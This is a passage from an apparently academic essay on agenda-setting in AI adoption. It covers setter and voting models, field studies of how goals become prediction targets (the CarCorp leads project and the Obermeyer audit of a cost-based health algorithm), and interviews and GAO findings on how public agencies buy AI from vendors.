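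The effect may depend on district size. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) studied Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used low status quo points and implicit threats of closure to get more than the median voter wanted. In 544 New York districts, *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* found that large districts behaved like budget-maximizing setters while small ones followed the median voter. Perhaps officials in small places find it harder to ignore their neighbours. It would be risky to apply the 14.3% figure to other settings, especially software. Rosenthal (2012) himself wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

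### Repeated offers and hidden information

In that structure, the setter knows what the other side wants and makes only one offer. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, drop both assumptions. To illustrate their reasoning on the same scale, suppose the vendor does not know whether the office wants 4 or 6, and refusal leaves the office at 0. An office that wants 4 would accept up to 8, and one that wants 6 would accept 10. The vendor might start at 10 and come down to 8 after a refusal. But a patient office that wants 6 will expect the lower offer and wait for it, so the vendor gets no more than 8 from either.

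The vendor can also start by offering about 2. An office that wants 4 accepts, because refusing would convince the vendor that the office wants 6. An office that does want 6 refuses, the vendor then holds out for 10, and the office accepts because it prefers 10 to 0. This strategy beats offering 8 if the vendor thinks the chance that the office wants 6 is above three in four. In the general model, private information can remove most of the setter's power or almost none of it, depending partly on what each side expects the other to do.

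The buyer may also be unable to judge an offer, which seems likely in many purchases of AI. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees several workable options and puts one forward to a responder who can evaluate it only some of the time. In the paper's main example, there are eight options and the responder can evaluate the offer one time in four. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides about 84% of the time, but the responder accepts only 34% of offers, because those it can't evaluate might benefit the proposer alone. Both sides would do better if the proposer could commit to offering only options that benefit both, or even if somebody picked an option at random. Letting the responder choose from a broad menu can also help both sides, but a narrow menu can make agreement less likely.

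Too much control can therefore hurt a setter, but the setter can sometimes recover by choosing what the other side learns. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that a setter that expects enough disagreement gains by revealing part of the relevant information, and that a test with two possible results is enough. A vendor's pass-or-fail demonstration could work this way.

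### The order of votes

The setter model also puts every option on a single scale, but the hospital's choice between billing, appointments and pain does not fit on one. Suppose three departments rank the projects as follows and decide by majority vote.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Billing (A) | Appointments (B) | Pain (C) |
| Outpatients | Appointments (B) | Pain (C) | Billing (A) |
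| Nursing | Pain (C) | Billing (A) | Appointments (B) |

Two of the three departments prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the committee chooses, a majority would prefer another.

The chair puts A against B first, then the winner against C. If the departments vote sincerely, meaning for whichever of the two projects they prefer, A beats B and then C beats A, so the hospital gets C, the pain project. But a far-sighted finance director would notice that if A wins the first round, it loses to C, finance's last choice, whereas B would beat C. Finance therefore votes for B over A, its favourite, and the hospital gets B, the appointments project.

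The chair in this example keeps their power even when the departments vote far-sightedly. A chair who wants the pain project brings it in last if the departments vote sincerely, but brings in billing last if they are far-sighted. In the far-sighted case, the first vote is between appointments and pain, but it effectively decides whether billing or pain wins, and outpatients and nursing prefer pain.

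McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976) that a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other if every option can be beaten by some other. This is almost always the case when options differ in two or more respects, such as cost and staff time. He extended the theorem to a much wider range of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), and noted that the votes can even end at an option that everybody likes less than some alternative.

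The theorem shows that such paths exist, but not that real committees follow them. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the chair would have to know everyone's preferences, and that members would have to vote for changes they barely prefer. Moving away from the centre of opinion may also take an impractical number of votes, or proposals that swing from one extreme to another. Under normal British and American parliamentary procedure, the last vote is between the surviving proposal and the status quo, so the chair can do no better than pick a favourite among the options that beat the status quo, as in the setter model.

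There is some evidence that order matters in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to include in its fleet. It concluded that a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, within some range of circumstances whose limits were unknown.

A chair who can adapt each proposal to the previous vote has more power than one who must announce the whole agenda in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies, in which a committee starts at *z* and the chair wants *w*. Majorities prefer *y* to *z*, *x* to *y*, and *w* to *x*. Over three rounds the chair proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and far-sighted members approve each one. If they refused *y*, the chair could use the remaining two rounds to reach *x*,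 which a majority likes less than *w*. In the three-member version, every member prefers the starting policy *z* to the final outcome *w*.

This power depends on a deadline. In related models without one, the chair is severely limited because members can keep reconsidering indefinitely. With a deadline and enough rounds, a chair who can add money for particular departments to a proposal gets the outcome the chair prefers under any voting rule that gives no single member a veto. Giving the nurses a veto could therefore protect them from being outvoted in this way.

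## Audits and field studies of how goals become prediction targets

Every department in the voting examples knew what it was voting for, but real AI projects often start with a vaguer aim, such as finding better customers or helping the sickest patients. Somebody has to choose a target variable for that aim, and that person has a good deal of agenda-setting power, even without a say over the budget. Researchers have studied this step by watching it happen inside companies and working backwards from finished systems.

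### A car loan project

The most detailed account is Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). In 2017 one of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. The study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. It follows a project at a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp sells these details to car dealers as "leads".

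CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues thought quality depended on the borrower's salary, and others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this to whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the borrower. Because dealers had different rules for approving loans, the business team and the data scientists settled on predicting which dealer was most likely to finance each borrower.

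The data scientists then reported that there were too few records to do this. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which borrowers they had approved, and dealers had little reason to. The data scientists asked the business team to start collecting this information. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

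CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and these scores improved its predictions of who would get a loan. The business team wondered whether machine learning could predict scores for the other 90%. But the scores came as ranges, and the ranges overlapped because each supplier drew them differently. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without the borrowers' consent. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts suggested simplifying the task so that the model only had to sort people into those with scores above 500 and those below. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, indicated that borrowers above 500 were much more likely to get a loan.

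This failed too, because many leads had a range of 476 to 525, which could mean either. The data scientist's best models were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Free tax data for each postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help without buying it first, and they decided against it. Two months later the company stopped the project.

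Business staff proposed most of these targets, and the data scientists found out which ones the data could support. The data scientists could therefore block a target, though they had no better one to offer. The dealers, who attended no meetings, effectively blocked the matching model by keeping their approval records to themselves. Borrowers had no part in any of the choices.

Matching gave most borrowers at least some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas the cutoff could exclude everyone below 500, including people like those dealers had financed before. But matching would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the cutoff might have sent them borrowers they usually ignored. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. They found that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and that data, cost and business needs had much more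 influence on the target.

Nobody in their account suggests defining a good lead as a borrower who gets a loan they can afford to repay. This omission isn't a nondecision under the test set out earlier, because there is no evidence that anybody had asked for such a definition. But it does show how far a project can go without anyone raising the question.

### When accuracy has a number and validity does not

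Passi and Barocas chose this project because its reformulations were unusually visible, although they saw similar dynamics in others. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same process more widely by interviewing 15 data scientists in health care and education in late 2023. The interviewees described past projects and worked through a hypothetical one. They wanted a target to be valid, capturing what they cared about, but also predictable, simple, cheap and usable elsewhere.

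These demands often conflicted, and interviewees tended to compromise on validity. One who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so they switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely related to the data already going into the model. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. By contrast, several interviewees had fixed minimums for accuracy. One used a cutoff of 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues think the difference arises because accuracy can be expressed as one number, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

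Colleagues outside the technical team could also decide the prediction target. An education analyst had built a measure of student "engagement" from several outcomes, but software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about their new features. The analyst thought the combined measure was more valid but went back to a single outcome that the engineers and managers regarded as hard data.

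In one case, a team was building a model to flag clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results well, but doctors had mostly tested people who already looked ill, and the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. The usual accuracy figures would not have revealed this problem. When the team found no way around it, a data scientist ended the project, although it had strong support.

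The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it from their own professional networks, so it can't show how often any of this happens. The pattern is plausible, though, and fits what happened at CarCorp. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set minimum standards for every criterion, including validity, before they start. They oppose making teams fix the target in advance, because people learn what the data can support by working with it. This seems sensible, but it would leave the choice of target with the people who already make it.

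For public bodies, the aim itself may also be in dispute. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for governments in five countries. They point out that a police force that wants to treat all crime equally could send officers to the areas with the most crime, or could try to make a response equally likely wherever a crime occurs. These policies need different models. One contractor, who built a risk score for knife crime among gang members, agreed on an accuracy target of around 75% with the police before starting work, but such a target doesn't determine which policy the predictions serve.

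### Four patients and two perfect models

Accuracy tests cannot settle what a model should predict, as an invented example shows. A clinic has four patients and enough nurses to give two of them extra help.

| Patient | Cost of care next year | Chronic conditions next year |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 2 |
| B | $9,000 | 3 |
| C | $4,000 | 6 |
| D | $3,000 | 5 |

One developer builds a model that perfectly predicts patients' costs, and another builds one that perfectly predicts their number of chronic conditions. The clinic helps the two patients with the highest predictions, who are A and B under the cost model and C and D under the illness model.

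A tester who compares each model's predictions with the outcome it was built to predict will find no errors in either. The disagreement appears only if the tester also checks the models against a second outcome. The cost model's patients have five of the 16 chronic conditions and account for $19,000 of the $26,000 in spending, while the illness model's patients have 11 conditions and account for $7,000. If the clinic wants to save money, patients A and B may be the right choice. The clinic can't decide what it wants by testing accuracy, and a tester who picks a second outcome is making the same kind of choice as the developer.

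### An algorithm that predicted cost

A widely used American algorithm used cost as a proxy for need, like the model in the earlier fairness case study. Health systems use such tools to choose patients for programmes that offer people with complex illnesses more nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools covered roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited the algorithm with data from a large academic hospital. The researchers had its inputs, its target and the patients' later health records as well as its output, which is usually all that outside researchers see.

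The main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same pattern.

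The algorithm predicted total costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An audit of costs alone would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Patients who receive less care cost less, so an accurate prediction of their costs will understate how ill they are.

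To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
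| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, to 26.7%, but made the prediction of cost moderately worse. The study is better known for a larger figure from a simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model could predict exactly, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a different target could achieve.

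Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors could refuse or add individual patients, but most of their choices followed a list ranked by a target someone else had chosen.

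The manufacturer does not appear to have been especially careless. The programme was partly meant to reduce costs, and patients with high future costs might well benefit from it. An actuaries' society had also compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. The industry's usual measure of quality therefore favoured the target that caused the problem, which is an example of mobilization of bias.

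The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in this national sample had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept working together, without payment, on a better target for a future version. The fix used existing statistical techniques but required the manufacturer's cooperation, because a hospital or patient could not change the target for everyone else.

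Later researchers have drawn on the case to design routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* presents a checklist, tried out on models of hospital readmission, that has users check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested the AEquity method on the same three kinds of target: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. Using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could identify the target that produced the least bias. A hospital could run such a check before building a model, but the method compares only targets that somebody has already listed.

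### Should organizations predict people's futures at all?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. It calls this "predictive optimization." A model that selects college applicants by their predicted first-year grades is an example, but one that copies admissions officers' past decisions is not, because it does not predict a future outcome.

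"Against Predictive Optimization" collects 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studies eight with especially serious consequences. In most of the eight, the prediction target is clearly narrower than what the organization cares about. COMPAS, which US courts use before trial, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years or miss a court date. The Allegheny child welfare tool predicts foster care placement or repeated referrals as a stand-in for maltreatment. The eight also include Optum's ImpactPro, the algorithm in the health care audit.

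Wang and colleagues argue that systems that base decisions on predictions about people are attractive because a clear target seems to take the politics out of a decision. Once an agency has agreed to predict re-arrest, for example, the best policy appears to be whatever predicts it most accurately. They list seven reasons why this fails, starting with the possibility that the decision changes the outcome. A higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so even a correct prediction may lead to a bad decision. The target may also fail to match the agency's goal, and the data may come from the wrong population. Some places used a pretrial tool even though violent reoffending there was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and the tool's thresholds led their courts to detain too many people.

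The remaining objections are that people's futures are hard to predict, that adjusting an algorithm cannot repair unequal treatment between groups, that a proper appeals process uses up the promised savings, and that people change their behaviour to suit the model. For example, a proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that redesign cannot easily remove these flaws, and that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it. At present, critics usually have to show that a system does harm, so reversing this burden would give them more power to block it.

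The eight cases do not show how common these failures are, because the researchers chose them for their consequences, and some of the evidence is partial or circumstantial. The main claim has changed a little between versions. The 2023 draft summarized its thesis as such systems being "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 version describes them as failing on their own terms. The later claim is easier to test because it concerns whether the systems deliver what their developers promise.

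*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, addresses a related worry, that arbitrary choices in building a model decide what happens to individuals. It found no such effect on outcomes. The paper adds that this result does not weaken the broader case against predictive optimization, and that people have repeatedly used requirements for human oversight to justify flawed systems. The health care audit gives some reason for the same caution, because if doctors mostly follow the ranking, the choice of target will matter whether or not a human has to approve the decision.

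The most serious reply to Wang and colleagues, which they present fairly themselves, is that human decisions also rest on targets, and people rarely state them. Officials who write rules for a welfare programme may begin with only a vague idea of who deserves help, and interest groups can then get their favoured categories, such as veterans, added to the rules. A judge who decides by experience does not have to state a goal. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research on American housing vouchers which found that priority rules mixed traditional ideas of the deserving poor with local ties and health needs. Outsiders can at least examine and dispute a stated target such as "total cost next year".

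The audit supports this reply up to a point. The researchers could retrain the model on illness and count who gained, which nobody can do with the unstated priorities of a hospital's doctors. But they could do this only because they had unusual access to the algorithm, which was already in use across the country. Wang and colleagues also point out that a simple formula that staff can work out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning, so an organization does not need machine learning to make its criteria explicit. An explicit target seems to be an advantage if the people it affects can find out what it is and get someone to change it, but the CarCorp borrowers could do neither.

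### Why the project existed

A model with a better target may still be aimed at the wrong question. In the example of the four patients, suppose extra nursing would keep B and D out of hospital but make no difference to A and C. If the clinic used a perfect model of either cost or illness, half of the help would go to someone who gains nothing from it. To choose well, the clinic would need to estimate how much each patient would benefit, which is a question about cause and effect. The designers of the health care programmes had assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

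Accurate predictions alone do not guarantee better outcomes, so Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a prediction system as a change of policy and study its effects on decisions and people's lives. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, a programme that used data to advise students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Because the programme combined data with help for students, the trial cannot show how much the predictions contributed. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which school pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect.

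Liu and colleagues also consider a wider range of alternatives. The money and staff time an organization spends on buying or building a model could go to something else, such as more nurses. They therefore treat the organization's goals and resources as part of the problem, because these help explain why anyone considered a prediction system. They warn that such a system can also lend legitimacy to cost-cutting that keeps help scarce.

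Audits and field studies rarely cover how the problem itself was chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare three prediction targets because the hospital already had a programme with limited places and an algorithm to fill them. They could not tell from their data whether anyone had proposed expanding the programme instead. An audit also needs an existing system, so it cannot examine a model that a hospital never built, such as one for pain. Interviews with data scientists have a similar gap, since interviewees usually join a project after someone else has decided to start it.

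A researcher inside a company is better placed to see this, but only if they are in the right meetings. Passi and Barocas begin their account when CarCorp's project manager already wants better leads. DataVector owned several other companies, including some in health, and a central team of eight to eleven data scientists served businesses across the group. Somebody had to decide which requests the team would take on, and a researcher would learn more about DataVector's deployment agenda from notes of those discussions than from any of the models.

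## Interviews with the officials who choose and buy AI

Few outsiders get into meetings like DataVector's, so researchers have interviewed people who attend similar ones. Most of this work concerns American public agencies, where officials choose projects, buy products and review what their colleagues want to buy. These officials can describe arguments that nobody wrote down, although they may forget some or describe them in ways that make themselves look good.

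### Disagreements inside three agencies

In *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues asked how agencies decide whether to create or adopt an AI tool. They found 19 state, city and county agencies that provided social services and had used, considered or dropped such tools, and emailed senior staff at each. Four replied, and three agencies took part. Contacts there put the researchers in touch with 16 people: six agency leaders, six staff who built or analysed AI tools, two managers of frontline staff and two frontline workers. The researchers thought these agencies were probably more advanced than most.

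Most participants wanted their agency to use more AI, but several said that winning over other leaders was one of their biggest difficulties. In one agency, developers had built a model that gave risk scores to possible cases of child maltreatment, to help frontline workers screen them. A director opposed it, and the agency never used it. The director belonged to a minority group, had been a teenage parent, and had once dealt with child services. The director assumed the model would not have helped their family. The developers' manager, who told this story, thought the director was mistaken because the model would have rated the family as very low risk.

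So one person was able to stop a finished model. But Kawakami and colleagues heard about it only from the manager, and the director might have given other reasons. Even if the manager was right about that family's score, the director may have doubted that the agency should be scoring families at all.

The same manager tried to avoid attorneys, complaining, "They only consider the risks and not the benefits." Attorneys had advised some other leaders and developers not to build a tool, because an opponent could use its output against the agency in a lawsuit. Whether a proposal goes ahead may therefore depend partly on whom its supporters consult.

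One research and development worker said that when agencies discuss what a tool should achieve, "the outcomes tend to be the things the agencies are interested in", such as federal targets, and not what matters to the people they serve. The worker had raised this objection for years and thought colleagues were tired of hearing it. One person's remark can't establish a general pattern, but this person had watched colleagues develop several tools, and an agency has an obvious reason to care about the measures the federal government judges it by.

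Frontline workers had little influence on these goals. Some agencies asked the workers' managers whether the variables with the most weight in a model made sense, and asked the workers to try a nearly finished tool. One worker said colleagues ran it without really evaluating it, perhaps because they were busy, feared insulting the developers, or did not know what feedback they wanted. Frontline staff wanted to be involved earlier, including in decisions about what the model should predict and whether workers could depart from its advice.

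Leaders and developers often attributed frontline workers' doubts to fear of losing their jobs or ignorance of machine learning, and tried to convince the workers of AI's value. The workers Kawakami and colleagues spoke to had more practical concerns. One pointed out that a tool is only as good as its data, and that somebody has to make sure staff enter the data consistently. This worker resented being told that using the tool only took the push of a button.

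This evidence does not quite meet the earlier test for a nondecision. The workers had a grievance, and the agencies' habit of consulting them late could keep it out of the early discussions. But the workers wanted a say in choosing the target, and the study does not describe a specific target that they proposed and failed to get considered. It would be worth asking the workers for an example.

*Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes another influential group, "hybrid" analysts with both technical skill and knowledge of their institution. Mahroof, Weerakkody and colleagues at the University of Bradford in Britain carried out 30 interviews with operational managers and analysts in one large public institution. They found tensions between the managers, the hybrid analysts, and the analysts who served the whole organization.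 The hybrid analysts were gaining influence, and the researchers suggest funding and training to make institutions less dependent on them. Like the data scientists at CarCorp, hybrid analysts can tell a manager which ideas the data will support, which helps explain their influence.

### The usual way for a city to buy AI

Most local governments buy AI from vendors, so procurement rules affect who can take part in the choice. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. The researchers started with their own professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. They explain that officials speak more openly to people they have reason to trust, but the method favoured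 large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, and most of the 19 worked in technology or innovation departments.

A fully competitive purchase usually has six steps, though not every city follows all of them. The steps begin with planning and end with use of the system, and they include a request for proposals, the scoring of bids, and a contract. In one city, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its project plan and its team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. Some cities also require the elected council to approve every contract.

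This process lets many people block a purchase but gives them much less say in which problem to work on, because they are comparing ways of doing something a department already wants to do. The usual criteria for software, such as security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, don't include whether the city should work on a different problem. Several employees also described rejecting AI systems because they were too expensive.

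Cities also have to sign a contract before they can use a paywalled system. After problems appeared, some employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### Purchases that skip the usual steps

Many AI tools reach city staff without a competition or a negotiated contract. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (2025), a guide for local governments by Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, describes several ways this happens, based on the same 19 interviews. The table combines their account with those of Johnson and colleagues and Kawakami and colleagues.

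| Route | How it works | Who may lose sight of it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending threshold | Staff buy a cheap tool with a government purchasing card | Procurement and IT staff |
| Free tool | An employee signs up online | Procurement and IT staff, and sometimes the employee's own manager |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides a system without charge | Procurement staff, in cities that review only paid purchases |
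| Piggyback contract | A city adopts a contract that another government has already negotiated | Staff who would have compared vendors or added terms on AI |
| Software update | A vendor adds AI to a product that the city already uses | Anyone who approved the original product, and often its users |

Spending thresholds spare cities the waste of holding a competition for every small purchase. A director of procurement told Johnson and colleagues that they help cities "triage risk" by concentrating on the most expensive projects. But an AI tool's price is a poor measure of what it can affect. A caseworker who pays $20 a month for a chatbot spends $240 a year, far below a threshold of, say, $10,000, but could use it on every case file.

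Who notices such a purchase depends on the city. In one city, an IT leader said that departments had a lot of autonomy and that his office had little control over, or even knowledge of, purchases below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including donations. A third built its AI review into the online system that staff already used for purchases, so reviewers were fairly confident they would catch any AI. One city employee said the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

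Donations can involve more than minor office tools. Johnson and colleagues cite Palantir, which gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". A city that uses a piggyback contract may know exactly what it is buying, but it often accepts terms that officials elsewhere negotiated for their own needs. Vendors can also add AI through an update, without a new purchase. Some employees struggled to switch off these features in software their city depended on, though one city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

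Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire AI in these ways more often than through formal competition. The interviews make this plausible, but 19 people are too few to reliably estimate how much of their AI cities acquire in these ways, especially when there are many purchases that officials do not see.

*The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, by the nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership, draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. The nonprofit found that public bodies were mostly buying ready-made tools such as writing assistants, and that they also got AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features of existing products. It also found that central IT agencies were increasingly negotiating one contract for a whole government. Under central purchasing, fewer people choose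 the products, but individual agencies still decide what to use them for.

A caseworker with a purchasing card or a free account can try an idea without persuading a committee, like the nurse with a general-purpose model. But reviewers then have no chance to stop a bad idea, and the caseworker can try only tools that vendors already sell cheaply or give away.

### What officials learn from vendors

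Vendors also affect what officials believe AI is for. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives considerably influenced what city staff learned about possible uses, often through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. Officials who were new to the subject did not know what else to ask, and vendors often left out basic information unless asked. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers.

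Officials who ask a vendor to explain its tool do not always get an answer. Kawakami and colleagues describe a city that used a vendor's AI tool to score the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the scores favoured repairs in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The city asked for an explanation, but the vendor refused because the information was proprietary. The city could see that the tool might be serving the wrong goal, but could not find out how the vendor had defined that goal. An official there also feared that vendors would reject stricter contracts and sell to less demanding customers.

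These are buyers' accounts, and Johnson and colleagues did not interview any vendors. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, for which they interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. They also analysed 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a 23-question form that a coalition of state and local governments developed for vendors. The researchers, who had volunteered with the coalition, recruited participants through it and through agencies that were evaluating or using AI, so the vendors in the sample may be more cooperative than most.

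The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors often treated the forms as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors did best at describing their systems' intended uses and limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark. But 22 got the lowest mark for information on training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Some vendors answered questions about performance with business benefits, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70% to 90%.

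Vendors are not solely to blame for this. One city official was not interested in how a system worked and wanted to know, "how does it solve the problem?" Most vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, partly because it could distinguish their products from worse ones. They also had reasons to withhold information from a public document, including legal risk and competitors. Several thought they could share more as they built a relationship with an agency.

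The registry is of limited use for choosing a problem because every form in it describes a product that somebody already sells. An official who wants help with building permits can compare permit tools, but one who browses for ideas will find only problems that vendors expect governments to pay to solve.

### When the agency asks and when the vendor offers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this difference in federal purchasing. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. Auditors reviewed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. They also interviewed Department of Commerce officials,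 mainly about government-wide initiatives.

In an agency-directed acquisition, the agency starts with a need and looks for AI to meet it. Homeland Security, for example, sought a generative AI tool to help communities draft plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. In a vendor-driven acquisition, a company introduces an AI capability the agency has not specifically asked for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot to it. Officials confirmed that the chatbot did not address any requirement they had defined.

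GAO sees advantages in both approaches. An agency that starts with its own need can plan deliberately and write suitable terms into the contract, but this takes time. Senior VA leaders said a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, and by then the technology is no longer new. A vendor can deliver improvements much faster, especially if it already sells them commercially. But without contract terms that cover AI, the agency runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and of a model that becomes less reliable over time.

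There is a reasonable case for letting vendors propose uses. They usually know better than officials what current systems can do, and they have seen what worked for other customers. GAO cites an estimate that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Officials at all five agencies reported difficulty getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A vendor can also raise a problem that an organization's staff have not been able to get onto its agenda. For example, a company with a good model for finding untreated pain might get a meeting with a hospital's finance director more easily than the ward nurses could.

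However, that company would exist only if it expected hospitals to pay for the model. Vendors have little reason to propose uses that save nobody money, or to suggest that an agency hire more staff instead. The shortage of experts also weakens the case for relying on vendors, because an agency without experts will have trouble checking a vendor's advice. VA officials working on a system for benefit claims said they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. When an agency has not defined what it wants, it is hard to tell later whether a product has failed.

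Agencies that start with their own need can also get poor results. VA commissioned a model to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, then retired it in January 2023 before putting it into regular use, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. To save time, Homeland Security obtained its disaster planning tool through an existing contract, so it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. It had retired the tool by February 2026. The Defense Department wanted quick results from Maven, which analyses imagery to identify potential military targets for people to assess, so it first funded Maven without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered.

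Agencies can sometimes refuse a vendor's terms. The Army turned down a proposal for targeting software with annual licence fees of about $300,000 per combat vehicle, or more than $500 million in total. As in the setter model, refusing is worth more to a buyer with a tolerable alternative, and the Army was looking into cheaper licences.

A mixed approach seems better than either extreme. The agency could describe the result it wants and let vendors propose ways to achieve it, which federal guidance from 2025 encourages. It could also give several vendors small contracts to test their systems before committing further, as Maven officials later did. This lets the agency choose the problem while using what vendors know about solutions. Someone in the agency would still have to notice the problem and write it down.

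GAO's own recommendations are narrower. It asked each of the four agencies to require officials to collect lessons from AI acquisitions, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. This should help in cases like VA's, which dropped its survey model without documenting what it had learned, even though it had other suicide prevention projects under way. But the recommendations would do little to record problems for which an agency never tried to buy anything. GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for their variety, so they can't show how often vendors rather than agencies start the process.

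### When buying a system makes policy

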